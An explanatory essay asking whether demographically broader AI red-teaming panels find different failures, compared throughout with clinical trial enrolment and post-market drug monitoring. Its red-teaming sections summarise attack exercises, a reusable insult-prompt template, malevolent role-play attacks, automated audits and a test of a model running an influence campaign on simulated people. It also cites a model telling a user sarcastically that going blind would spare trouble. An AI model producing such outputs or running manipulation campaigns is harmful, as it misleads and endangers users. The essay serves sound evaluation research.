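# Does a demographically broader panel of AI red-teamers and raters find different failures? A comparison with clinical trial enrolment

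## Red teams, rating panels and drug trials

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that its developers learn of the failures before users meet them. Some people write the inputs, and the same people or others judge whether each output counts as a failure. In a clinical trial, volunteers similarly take a medicine under supervision, and investigators record what goes wrong before doctors can prescribe it widely. Both methods depend on a sample of people. Some medicines have turned out to harm mainly one group of patients, and this was discovered only once they were in wide use. Some researchers suspect that AI testing has the same weakness, because the people who do it are so alike.

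After COVID-19 vaccines went into general use, VAERS, the US database of health problems that follow vaccination, received reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Males aged 12 to 17 were the most affected group. The finding led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for them, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. A more varied trial might not have helped much. Trials can miss reactions this rare even when they enrol the affected group, mostly because they have too few participants for a case to be likely.

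A chatbot's failures can be just as local, and a tester who reads only one language can miss those that appear in another. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a researcher in China, who compared a language model's answers in English and Chinese when asked whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight. In English, the model replied that long use would inevitably ruin the user's vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would spare trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

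### From first dose to general use

Drug developers test a new medicine in people in phases. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug so that investigators can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, investigators give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease and look for signs that it works and for its more common side effects. In phase 3, they compare the drug with an alternative, such as a placebo or the existing treatment, by randomly assigning several hundred to several thousand patients to one or the other.

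Comparing the drug with a placebo matters for harms as well as benefits. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient after taking the drug, even a broken leg, while an adverse reaction is a harmful response that the drug causes. If 6% of patients on the drug get a rash and 2% of those on placebo do, the drug probably causes most of the rashes in the first group, though nobody can tell which ones.

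A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the trials show that the drug works for a stated use and whether its benefits outweigh its known risks. The regulator bases this decision mostly on results for the enrolled patients as a whole. The decision does not establish that the drug is safe for every subgroup, and trials often include too few members of a subgroup to show this.

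Once a drug is on the market, it reaches people unlike those in the trial, such as those who are older, pregnant or taking other medicines. Regulators may require further studies (phase 4), and manufacturers, doctors and patients report suspected reactions. This monitoring is called pharmacovigilance. Weidinger and colleagues, who want AI evaluation to borrow from it, argue that side effects in under-tested populations are nearly impossible to anticipate before release. They also describe how US health officials drew on race-based failures of medical devices, recorded in an FDA incident database, in new guidelines about who should take part in trials of such devices.

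### How a red-teaming exercise runs

The term "red team" comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. During the Cold War the enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's use from the military to computer security, where red teams break into systems to find vulnerabilities, and then to generative AI, where they increasingly try to provoke hateful, biased or plainly wrong answers before users do.

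*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early exercise at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in unusual detail, with the instructions, pay, ratings and 38,961 attacks all published. The prompt writers (the people who compose the inputs) were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They were told to "make the AI behave badly" and given a short list of example topics, but were otherwise free to choose what to try. Each wrote a line about their plan, then talked with the model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the writer saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the writer scored the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left the definition of "harmful" to the writers.

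In this stage, each person was also a rater, someone who judges whether an output is a failure. In a second stage, three reviewers other than the writer reread each of 1,000 transcripts, scored it on the same scale and tagged it with up to two of 20 topics. Agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 for the writer and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the writer's own score was also dropped.

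Ganguli and colleagues also trained a model on the writers' choices between paired replies. They used its scores for the conversations as another measure of harm, and used the same model to build safer versions of the chatbot. The crowdworkers' judgments about which reply was worse therefore influenced both how harm was measured and how the safer chatbots behaved.

The last step is a report, which in this case sorted the attacks by topic and by success. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics. The report also noted that no crowdworker attacked the models' coding ability, although the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that a model would play a malevolent character when asked, a kind of attack missing from the crowdworkers' dataset. The choice of attackers evidently made some difference, but staff differ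 from crowdworkers in expertise and in familiarity with the model, and this is not evidence about age, sex or ethnicity.

### What breadth could change

In this section, an evaluation's panel is the people who write its prompts and rate the outputs. The panel's demographic breadth is how many groups, by sex, age, ethnicity, language, region, disability and the like, it includes in useful numbers. Breadth could matter in two ways, and either could occur without the other. A broader panel might write different prompts, as when a Basque speaker tests the model in Basque. Or the prompts might stay much the same while the raters count different outputs as failures, because one reader is offended by a transcript that another finds harmless. Breadth might also change neither, with the instructions, the time spent testing and the model determining most of the failures found.

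A fair test would hold the number of people, their hours, their instructions and the model fixed, and vary only who the people are. It would also compare the failure modes, or recurring kinds of bad output, that each panel finds. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output judged to be a failure, but two panels with the same rate can find different failure modes. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. A crowdworker who does this can make many successful attacks while finding a single failure mode.

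The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A drug reaction has to be observed in the patient's own body, but once someone has thought of a test prompt, anyone can run it and easily change the user's age or dialect.

### Who has sat on panels

Of the 324 crowdworkers, 115 answered a demographic survey. Ninety-four, or 81.7%, were white (the paper's text gives 79%). One was Hispanic, compared with nearly a fifth of the national population. Nobody was under 25, two were 65 or older, and 106 reported no disability. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Women slightly outnumbered men, 60 to 54.

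Even these figures may overstate how broad the panel was, because about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. A group could make up a tenth of the members and write almost none of the prompts. Nobody can check whether this happened, because the company collected the data anonymously. For the same reason, neither Ganguli and colleagues nor anyone else using their large public dataset can examine whether a writer's background affected the type or success of the attacks.

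According to *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study from Google DeepMind, most members of earlier red teams identified as white, cisgender, heterosexual and without disabilities. Its own participants were more varied by ethnicity:

| Group | Ganguli and colleagues (the 115 who answered) | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.9% | 12.8% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 7.3% |
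| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The participants spent 1,614 hours red-teaming and 1,622 hours rating. All of them lived in the United States, for what the researchers called logistical reasons.

Laboratories have also turned to experts. OpenAI engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law, to test GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that choosing people by their record in these fields had favoured the highly educated and those with industry experience, and that they typically had ties to "English-speaking, Western countries". It thought the selection had "likely influenced" how the testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It added that its way of finding researchers probably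 favoured the risks that most concerned academics and AI firms. OpenAI had no second panel to compare, so its account of these effects is a guess about its own exercise.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 100 outside testers on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. That range is much wider, but with so few testers, some languages probably had only one or two speakers.

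Outside testing has since widened in more than one way. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. OpenAI's partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) are the specialist organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Regional experts could directly add demographic breadth, while specialist assessors add independence and technical skill, but not necessarily demographic breadth.

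Public events are among the most open forms of red teaming. More than 2,000 volunteers, some with no programming knowledge, attacked leading language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues took the event as proof that organisers can bring together a wider range of perspectives than most companies have in-house.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other disciplines on red-teaming. One said that the field "could naturally collaborate with humanities and social science scholars". Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the finding applies better to the makers of public datasets than to the red teams of large laboratories.

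Ten of the 22 interviewees, however, reused other people's datasets, and often adopted the definitions of harm along with the prompts. One who built his own dataset, about social stigmas, gathered candidates from papers and conversations, then kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. The panel's background clearly shaped what this test covered, although nobody measured which failures the discarded stigmas would have exposed.

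For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 practitioners in China. Their average age was 26, and two were women. Few drew on any research about users. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave vague and scattered answers, such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, and customers of the platform. At one social media company, a team of four divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only what was on the list. A more varied team working this way might well find the same failures, because its members would have little chance to use what they know.

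Who should take part in red teaming is still unsettled. Ganguli and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2022, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, raises it again.

### How much of the work programs now do

Programs now write prompts and rate outputs on a large scale, partly because of the volume involved. An organiser of red-teaming competitions told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that one contest had produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. But 11 of the 15 red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools and did not rely on the ones available.

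The large laboratories have gone further. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, on a 2026 model, describes internal and external attempts at jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which the company's own programs attack the model.

Anthropic's main broad test of a model's behaviour is an audit in which one model probes another and a third scores the result on about 30 dimensions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic considered the audit alongside reports from pilot users and testing by outside organisations. Many of the people involved now do their work before the sessions run, when the scenarios are written and the dimensions chosen. A narrow group could leave gaps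 in either that thousands of automated sessions would not fill.

Programs can also stand in for the people an AI system affects. In September 2026 Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign aimed at simulated people. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human.

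## How a drug trial can miss a reaction confined to one group

Investigators see a reaction only if someone prone to it takes the drug, reacts before the trial ends and has the reaction recorded. If a reaction is confined to one group, the chance of seeing it depends mainly on how common it is in that group and how many of the group's members take the drug.

### The chance of seeing a case

Suppose that each member of a group has the same probability p of reacting, independently of the others. One member escapes the reaction with probability 1 − p, and all n members escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one case occurs is therefore

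1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 3,000 people receive the drug in a trial, and 5% of them belong to a group in which 1 person in 200 reacts to it. Nobody outside the group reacts. The trial then includes 150 people from the group, and the chance that at least one of them reacts is about 53%.

One case would rarely convince anyone, since people in trials also fall ill for other reasons. If investigators begin to suspect the drug only after three cases, their chance drops to about 4%, because no case (47%), one case (36%) and two cases (13%) cover nearly all the possibilities. Enrolling more of the group helps a great deal, even if the trial as a whole stays the same size:

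| Group's share of 3,000 | Members taking the drug | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least three | Highest risk still plausible if no case occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 14% | under 0.1% | about 1 in 10 |
| 5% | 150 | 53% | 4% | 1 in 50 |
| 10% | 300 | 78% | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| 20% | 600 | 95% | 58% | 1 in 200 |

The last column uses the rule of three, by which the true risk is probably no higher than 3/n if none of n people reacts. This limit is the risk p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no reactions, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Seeing no reactions in 150 people is therefore compatible with a risk of 2%, four times the one in the example.

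Real trials are often less likely to detect the reaction. If half of the 3,000 participants receive a placebo, only 75 members of the group take the drug, and the chance of seeing at least one case falls to 31%. An international guideline sets a minimum of 1,500 people for assessing the safety of long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening. If 5% of them belong to the group and none has the reaction, the rule of three can exclude only risks above about 1 in 25.

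All this applies only when a reaction is striking enough for one or a few cases to attract notice. For a common complaint such as headache, investigators have to compare rates to see whether the drug raises them more in one group than in everyone else. If the group makes up a fraction f of the trial, detecting such a difference takes roughly 1/(f(1 − f)) times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The trial needs more people because each part of it gives a noisier estimate than the whole, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their noise together. The multiplier is 4 for a group that makes up half the trial and 21 for one that makes up 5%.

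### Four ways to miss a reaction

A trial may include no members of a group, or too few to show the reaction. Investigators may enrol enough members but never report their results separately. Or someone may notice a difference but leave the dose and label unchanged. Broader enrolment can bring enough members of the group into the trial, but it can't ensure that anyone analyses their results separately or acts on what they find.

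In 1977 the FDA advised that women who could become pregnant should stay out of early drug trials unless the disease was life-threatening. The advice was partly a response to thalidomide, which many women outside the United States had taken in early pregnancy and which had caused more than 10,000 birth defects. According to *Women's Health* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), drug companies then also left women out of many later, larger trials. The FDA reversed its advice in 1993.

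GAO examined 36 applications for new drugs, submitted between August 1998 and December 2000, and still found gaps. One application had no women in its early safety trials. Another was for a drug approved for use in men, although no men had taken part in its pivotal studies, the main trials of whether it worked. GAO did not link any specific reaction to these gaps.

Benoxaprofen shows how small numbers can hide a deadly reaction. More than 500,000 people in Britain took this arthritis drug between 1980 and 1982, according to *The Avoidable Scandal*, a study of the case. It leaves the body slowly, so patients needed only one dose a day, which was a selling point for elderly people who had trouble managing their medicines. The British government suspended the drug's licence in August 1982, after 3,500 reports of adverse reactions, including 61 deaths. Teeling Smith noted in *Adverse reactions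 and the community* (1982) that the deaths unique to benoxaprofen came from liver damage in the elderly.

Those figures amount to about one reported death for every 8,000 patients of all ages. The risk to elderly patients must have been higher, and doctors do not report every death. Still, at the reported rate, a trial of 3,000 patients would have had only about a 31% chance of seeing at least one death. Investigators might have had an earlier warning from blood tests, because women over 70 cleared the drug unusually slowly, and a small study can measure slow clearance before anyone falls ill.

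Carbamazepine, a medicine for epilepsy, bipolar disorder and facial nerve pain, can in very rare cases cause Stevens–Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels away. Maliepaard, Taams and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ethnicity-Specific Drug Safety Data in European Medicines Agency Registration Dossiers* that these reactions are more common in South-East Asian populations than in white ones, partly because of HLA-B\*15:02, a variant of an immune-system gene that greatly raises the risk. They put the variant's frequency at about 8% in Malays, 7.5% in Thais, 2–6% in Indians and 1.9–12.4% in Han Chinese.

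A trial can look diverse and still include very few people at risk. Suppose a trial gave the drug to 150 Malay patients and 8% of them carried the variant. Only 12 would be carriers, and even if none of them reacted, the true risk to carriers could be as high as 22%.

In GAO's sample, 17% of the applications gave no safety results by sex, although a 1998 regulation required them. GAO counted an application as giving these results even if it did so for only one study, so the true gaps were probably wider.

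Results by ethnicity often appear in a company's application but not on the label that doctors read. Maliepaard and colleagues compared the two for 25 drugs sold in both the European Union and Singapore. Of the 24 applications they could examine, 23 gave safety data for specific ethnic groups, but only 8 of the 25 EU labels and 9 of the 25 Singapore labels did. The EU label for sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, states that nobody needs a different dose because of race, but doesn't list which races the company studied or how many people of each. The statement may well be correct, but a doctor in Singapore can't judge from the label how well it applies to a Malay patient.

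Safety differences that were noticed but not acted on are harder to judge, because inaction may be right. Half the applications in GAO's sample reported some difference in safety between men and women, and 17% reported a statistically significant one. Neither the companies nor the FDA's reviewers judged any of these differences clinically relevant, and nobody recommended different doses for men and women. But 61% of the FDA's medical reviews did not discuss the companies' comparisons of safety in men and women, so a reader cannot tell from those reviews whether the FDA considered the differences and dismissed them or overlooked them. GAO did not investigate whether any patient was harmed as a result.

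### Eight of ten withdrawn drugs

A popular account blames women's adverse drug reactions mostly on enrolment, because companies tested the drugs on men. The statistic most often cited for it comes from GAO's *Drug Safety*, a January 2001 letter to four members of Congress. Ten prescription drugs had been withdrawn from the US market since the start of 1997, and eight of them posed greater health risks for women than for men. *Redesigning medicine*, a 2025 review, overstates this finding by saying the eight drugs were withdrawn because their effects were more severe in women, which GAO did not say.

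GAO divided the eight drugs into two sets of four:

| Drug | Used for | Main harm | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondimin, Redux | Weight loss | Heart-valve disease | Mostly women |
| Rezulin | Diabetes | Liver failure | More women than men |
| Lotronex | Irritable bowel syndrome | Bowel inflammation from poor blood flow | Approved for women only |
| Posicor | High blood pressure, angina | Slowed heart; interactions with 26 drugs | Both sexes widely |
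| Seldane, Hismanal | Allergies | Dangerous heart rhythm | Both sexes widely |
| Propulsid | Digestive problems | Dangerous heart rhythm | Both sexes widely |

Women may have suffered more harm from Pondimin, Redux, Rezulin and Lotronex simply because more of them took these drugs. Posicor, Seldane, Hismanal and Propulsid are better evidence of a biological difference. Seldane, Hismanal and Propulsid can lengthen the interval between the heart muscle's contractions, which can trigger torsades de pointes, a sometimes fatal heart rhythm. That interval is naturally longer in women, and male hormones seem to make the heart less sensitive to these drugs.

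Even these cases do not show that the trials had too few women. The letter gives no enrolment figures for any of the ten drugs. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of safety, according to the letter, because they depend on what else doctors can prescribe and how people use a drug. Rezulin stayed on sale, despite deaths from liver failure, until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The harm from Seldane arose when patients took it with medicines that its label warned against.

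GAO's July report is the better evidence on enrolment. Women made up 52% of participants across the 36 applications and men 39%; the sex of the rest was not given. Every application had enough women in its pivotal studies to show whether the drug worked in women. But women were only 22% of participants in the small early trials that set the dose, where investigators would have their first chance to notice that a dose was too high for many women.

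These applications were for newer drugs than the ten that had been withdrawn, most of which the FDA had approved before 1998. The older trials may have included a smaller share of women. But FDA surveys in 1983 and 1988 found that trials usually enrolled men and women in proportion to how common the disease was in each sex. In 1992, GAO concluded that women were still underrepresented, but that most trials had enough women to detect sex differences. The more persistent complaint, from 1983 onwards, was that companies seldom analysed the results by sex.

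A trial can miss a rare reaction even when most participants are women. The later, larger trials in GAO's sample included an average of about 2,450 women per application. If all of them had taken the drug and it caused a reaction in 1 woman in 10,000, the chance of at least one case would have been about 22%. The actual chance would have been lower because some of the women took a placebo.

Withdrawals have since become less frequent. Jenkins, Munoz and colleagues (2021), in *Food and Drug Administration Beyond the 2001 Government Accountability Office Report*, counted 19 for safety reasons between January 2001 and January 2018, or about one a year, compared with two or three a year in GAO's period. The FDA has not sought to remove any drug approved since 2005 for causing torsades or other abnormal rhythms. Regulators adopted an international guideline that year on measuring a new drug's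 effect on the heart's electrical cycle. Investigators can detect this effect in a modest number of volunteers, long before anyone develops an abnormal rhythm. Better measurement of the mechanism therefore explains the improvement at least as well as broader enrolment does.

### Whether women have more reactions

Many articles state that women have adverse drug reactions up to twice as often as men. In *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research*, Boulicault, Gompers and colleagues (2025) traced this claim from a much-cited 2020 review, through further reviews, to a handful of studies two or three decades old. One of these studies, based on a British monitoring system, found that women were 1.6 times as likely as men to have a reaction reported.

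Women also take more medicines than men, and a raw count of reports does not adjust for this. In *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates*, Rushovich, Gompers and colleagues (2023) compared reports to the FDA from 2014 to 2019 with a national survey of drug use. Of nearly 20 million adverse events, 63.3% were in women. Across 356 drugs, women's share of reports closely followed their share of users, with a correlation of 0.74.

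Before the adjustment, women had 45.1% more reported events than men for the typical drug. After it, they had 15.0% more, with a plausible range from 15.8% fewer to 57.6% more. The probability that women had between 50% and 100% more events fell from 39.3% to 4.9%.

This refutes the twofold claim, but it does not show that the rates are equal. The best single estimate is still a 15% excess, and the probability that the true difference lies within 5% of zero is only 17%. Boulicault and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2023 study, describe the adjusted rates as "very similar", which is a stronger claim than their figures can establish. The reports are also voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often users of a drug react.

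An average over hundreds of drugs can hide large differences in a few of them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Analysis of Adverse Event Reports for Sex Differences*, found differences between the sexes in the reports for 307 of 668 drugs, and identified 736 specific drug-event pairs. With so many comparisons, these are best treated as leads to follow up. *Redesigning medicine* cites a review of 86 drugs in which 76 had higher pharmacokinetic values, such as concentrations in the blood, in women. A higher concentration does not always cause more harm, so this is compatible with a small average difference in reactions.

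### The zolpidem dispute

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien, is the standard example of a drug whose dose was wrong for women. The FDA approved it in 1992 and halved the recommended dose for women in 2013. *Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) shows from the regulatory record that the history is more complicated.

The change began with Intermezzo, a low-dose version for people who wake in the middle of the night. The FDA feared they would still be drowsy when they drove in the morning. Its maker, Transcept, ran a driving test with 20 men and 20 women and found no clinically significant impairment four hours after the dose, although the lightest participant, a woman, fell asleep at the wheel. The FDA rejected the drug again. Transcept then proposed half the dose for women, based on old data rather than a new trial, and the FDA approved Intermezzo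 in November 2011. Transcept's data showed that the lower dose also worked in men.

The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) extended the lower dose for women to Ambien and similar products. The agency considered driving risky when the drug's level in the blood was above about 50 nanograms per millilitre. In trials with roughly 250 women and 250 men, about 15% of the women and 3% of the men were above that level eight hours after a standard 10 mg dose. When the threshold lies near the top of the range, a moderate difference in average blood levels can produce a fivefold difference in the share of people above it. The FDA also wanted doctors to consider the lower dose for men, but Zhao and colleagues found that much of the later advocacy left this out.

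These differences are in blood levels, and there is less evidence of harm. Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth (2019) reanalysed an earlier study and reviewed the literature in *Zolpidem and Gender*. On average, women cleared the drug 35% more slowly than men. Yet no clinical trial showed more adverse reactions in women, and road tests found no impairment in either sex eight hours after 10 mg. They concluded that the evidence did not support the lower dose and that it might leave some women's insomnia undertreated.

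Their clearance figures do suggest that halving the dose for women reduces it too much. A woman whose clearance is 35% lower than a man's gets about 54% more total exposure to the drug than he does at the same dose, and about 23% less at half the dose.

Researchers also dispute whether body weight explains the difference. Zhao and colleagues reproduce five studies from the FDA's files. In three, women cleared the drug significantly more slowly, but after adjustment for weight none showed a significant difference, and in one the direction reversed. They cite the 2019 paper in support, quoting a passage that names weight as the real variable, but the paper's abstract states that weight did not explain the difference. The FDA had also found that weight alone did not predict how fast a person cleared the drug. The evidence suggests that weight accounts for part of the difference, and perhaps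 most of it in some studies.

The evidence on driving is not settled either. Coe's dissertation, based on simulator tests, found that for 8.5 hours after a 10 mg bedtime dose, people were as impaired as they would be by alcohol at the legal limit. That supports the FDA's general concern about impairment the next morning, but not necessarily different doses for men and women. Canada also adopted a lower dose for women, while the European Medicines Agency judged the data insufficient.

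Regulators had blood levels from hundreds of women, and the experts disagreed about whether the difference from men mattered. A lack of women in trials is therefore a poor explanation for any of this.

### What sex and ancestry stand in for

A demographic category can predict a reaction without causing it. Suppose 1 person in 200 in some group reacts to a drug. The cause might be a gene variant that 5% of the group carry and that makes 1 carrier in 10 react (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200). Investigators who know only the group need to give the drug to 600 members for a 95% chance of seeing a reaction. If they can test for the variant, they need only 30 carriers.

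The genetic test also identifies individuals at risk more accurately than ancestry does. In a population where 8% carry HLA-B\*15:02, a warning based on ancestry would worry the 92% who do not, and would miss carriers from other populations. Rasburicase, which doctors give to some cancer patients to break down uric acid, can destroy the red blood cells of people with G6PD deficiency. This inherited enzyme deficiency is more common in people of African or Mediterranean ancestry, but a blood test can detect it in anyone. But investigators can test for a cause only once they know of it, and a difference between ethnic groups may be their first clue that a gene is involved.

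Genes can also affect the right dose. Chinese patients in Singapore need less warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, than Indian patients there. Maliepaard and colleagues attribute much of the difference to two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, whose variants differ in frequency between the two populations. Giving both groups the same dose would put some patients at risk of bleeding and others at risk of clots.

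When a drug affects men and women differently, the reason is often weight. The same tablet produces a higher concentration in a smaller body, and women weigh less than men on average. In a quarter of the applications that GAO examined, the company reported a difference between men and women and attributed it to weight. Yet only three of the 36 drugs had doses adjusted for weight, and all three were given by injection or infusion. With the other drugs, a small man could have the same excessive concentration as a small woman, and a label that divided patients by sex would not help him. Age can matter too. One zolpidem study that Zhao and colleagues cite found that elderly men cleared the drug most slowly.

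The same distinction applies to a Basque speaker who tests an AI model in Basque. She contributes her knowledge of the language, which her ancestry may predict but does not give her.

Broad categories are poor proxies because they combine people whose risk of a reaction differs. Of the 24 applications that Maliepaard and colleagues examined, 20 gave safety data for "Asian" patients, but only three gave it for Ind ​ians and one for Chinese patients. Chinese people make up about three quarters of Singapore's population.

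## How such reactions are found after approval, and which are still missed

Once a drug is on sale, far more people take it than any trial could enrol. In the trial example, 1 in 200 members of one group react to the invented drug. If a million people take it and 5% of them belong to that group, about 250 will react. Even if only 1 in 20 of these reactions is reported, the regulator receives about a dozen reports, whereas the trial was unlikely to produce even three cases. But somebody still has to notice those dozen reports among millions and recognise what the patients have in common.

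### From a report to a warning

In the United States, anyone who suspects a reaction can report it to the FDA through a programme called MedWatch, or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. Both kinds of report go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase. By the end of 2019, VigiBase held more than 21 million reports from over 130 countries, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

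Since these reports cannot give a drug's risk, analysts look for disproportionality, meaning that a drug and an event appear together in more reports than they would by coincidence. They compare the observed number with an expected one:

expected reports = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the event) ÷ all reports

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 10,000 name the drug and 5,000 name liver failure. The drug appears in 1% of all reports, so if the two were unrelated, it should appear in about 1% of the liver failure reports, or 50. If it appears in 150, that is three times the expected number.

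Small counts can produce large ratios by luck. The Uppsala centre therefore uses a measure called the information component:

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

A value of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and 1 means roughly twice as many. Adding 0.5 to both numbers pulls the ratio towards 1 when there are few reports. Analysts also calculate a 95% range of plausible values, and usually raise an alert if its lower end is above 0.

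An alert is only a reason to look further. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins to lower their cholesterol. The FDA investigated, and neither it nor later epidemiological studies found an increased risk, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* recounts. With millions of drug–event pairs to compare, some will stand out by chance, and others because people who take the drug are older or sicker than average. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, warn that researchers often misunderstand the method's purpose and draw wrong conclusions from it.

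Clinicians then review the individual cases to check whether the symptoms began soon after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and returned if the patient took it again. They also check whether something else could explain the symptoms. In the European Union, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) considers such reports together with trials and other studies, and can recommend more research or a change to the label. In the United States, companies update a label's safety section most often on the basis of reports about individual patients.

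### Looking inside subgroups

Analysts can do the same calculation for one subgroup at a time, using only reports about men, for example, to work out both the observed and the expected number. This can reveal a pattern that the whole database hides. Chandler (2018), in *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males*, followed up an alert of this kind from VigiBase. Aseptic meningitis is an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord without a bacterial infection, and in rare cases a medicine causes it. The medicines here were the antibiotic amoxicillin and its combination with clavulanic acid:

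| Drug | Sex | Observed reports | Expected reports | Observed ÷ expected | Lower limit of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | Men | 26 | 7 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| Amoxicillin | Women | 21 | 9 | 2.3 | −0.14 |
| Amoxicillin with clavulanic acid | Men | 18 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| Amoxicillin with clavulanic acid | Women | 6 | 9 | 0.7 | −3.14 |

The lower limits come from a 99.9% range, stricter than the usual 95% because dividing the reports into subgroups means many more comparisons. For the combination drug, reports from men alone produced an alert, but the full database did not.

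Some of the reports on men were duplicates and some named both drugs, so together they described 36 separate patients. Several of these patients fell ill again after retaking the antibiotic, which makes coincidence unlikely. Chandler also argued that men might be more susceptible because the reaction seems to involve a type of immune response that tends to be stronger in men.

The evidence that the drugs can cause meningitis is stronger than the evidence that men are at greater risk. For amoxicillin alone, women also had more than twice the expected number of reports, and some of the laboratory evidence for the immune mechanism came from two women. The alert for the combination drug also barely met the threshold, since one report fewer would have put the lower limit below 0.

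Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, turned this kind of search into a systematic screen of VigiBase, covering subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, pregnancy and underlying illness. Its main rule flags a drug and event that meet three conditions: they are reported together disproportionately often within the subgroup, again using the 99.9% range; they do not already produce an alert in the database as a whole; and their ratio of observed to expected reports is more than twice as high in the subgroup as in everyone else. The second condition limits the screen to risks that routine monitoring would overlook.

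### A test against what regulators discussed

*Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk* (Mahaux, Powell and colleagues, 2023) tested how many subgroup risks this screen would find. The drug company GSK funded the study and employed most of the researchers. Two health professionals read the minutes of PRAC's meetings from 2015 to 2019 and picked out every discussion of a drug that might be riskier for some patients than for others. After exclusions, 27 examples remained. The researchers then ran the screen on more than 13 million FAERS reports and counted an example as detected if at least one matching combination of drug, event and subgroup produced an alert.

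The screen detected two of the 27. When the researchers dropped the condition that the database as a whole must show no alert, it detected 14:

| Characteristic | Examples | Detected by the original rule | Detected by the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 1 | 10 |
| Sex | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Underlying illness | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Pregnancy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 2 | 14 |

The rows add up to more than 27 because some examples involve two characteristics, such as elderly patients with cancer.

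The looser rule does better because a reaction concentrated in one group can still be common enough to stand out among all patients. But it also produced 1,312,922 alerts for reviewers to sort through, instead of 193,656. Routine screening of the whole database would have found 81% of the combinations the looser rule detected. It may therefore be more efficient to find the reaction first and then check which patients have it.

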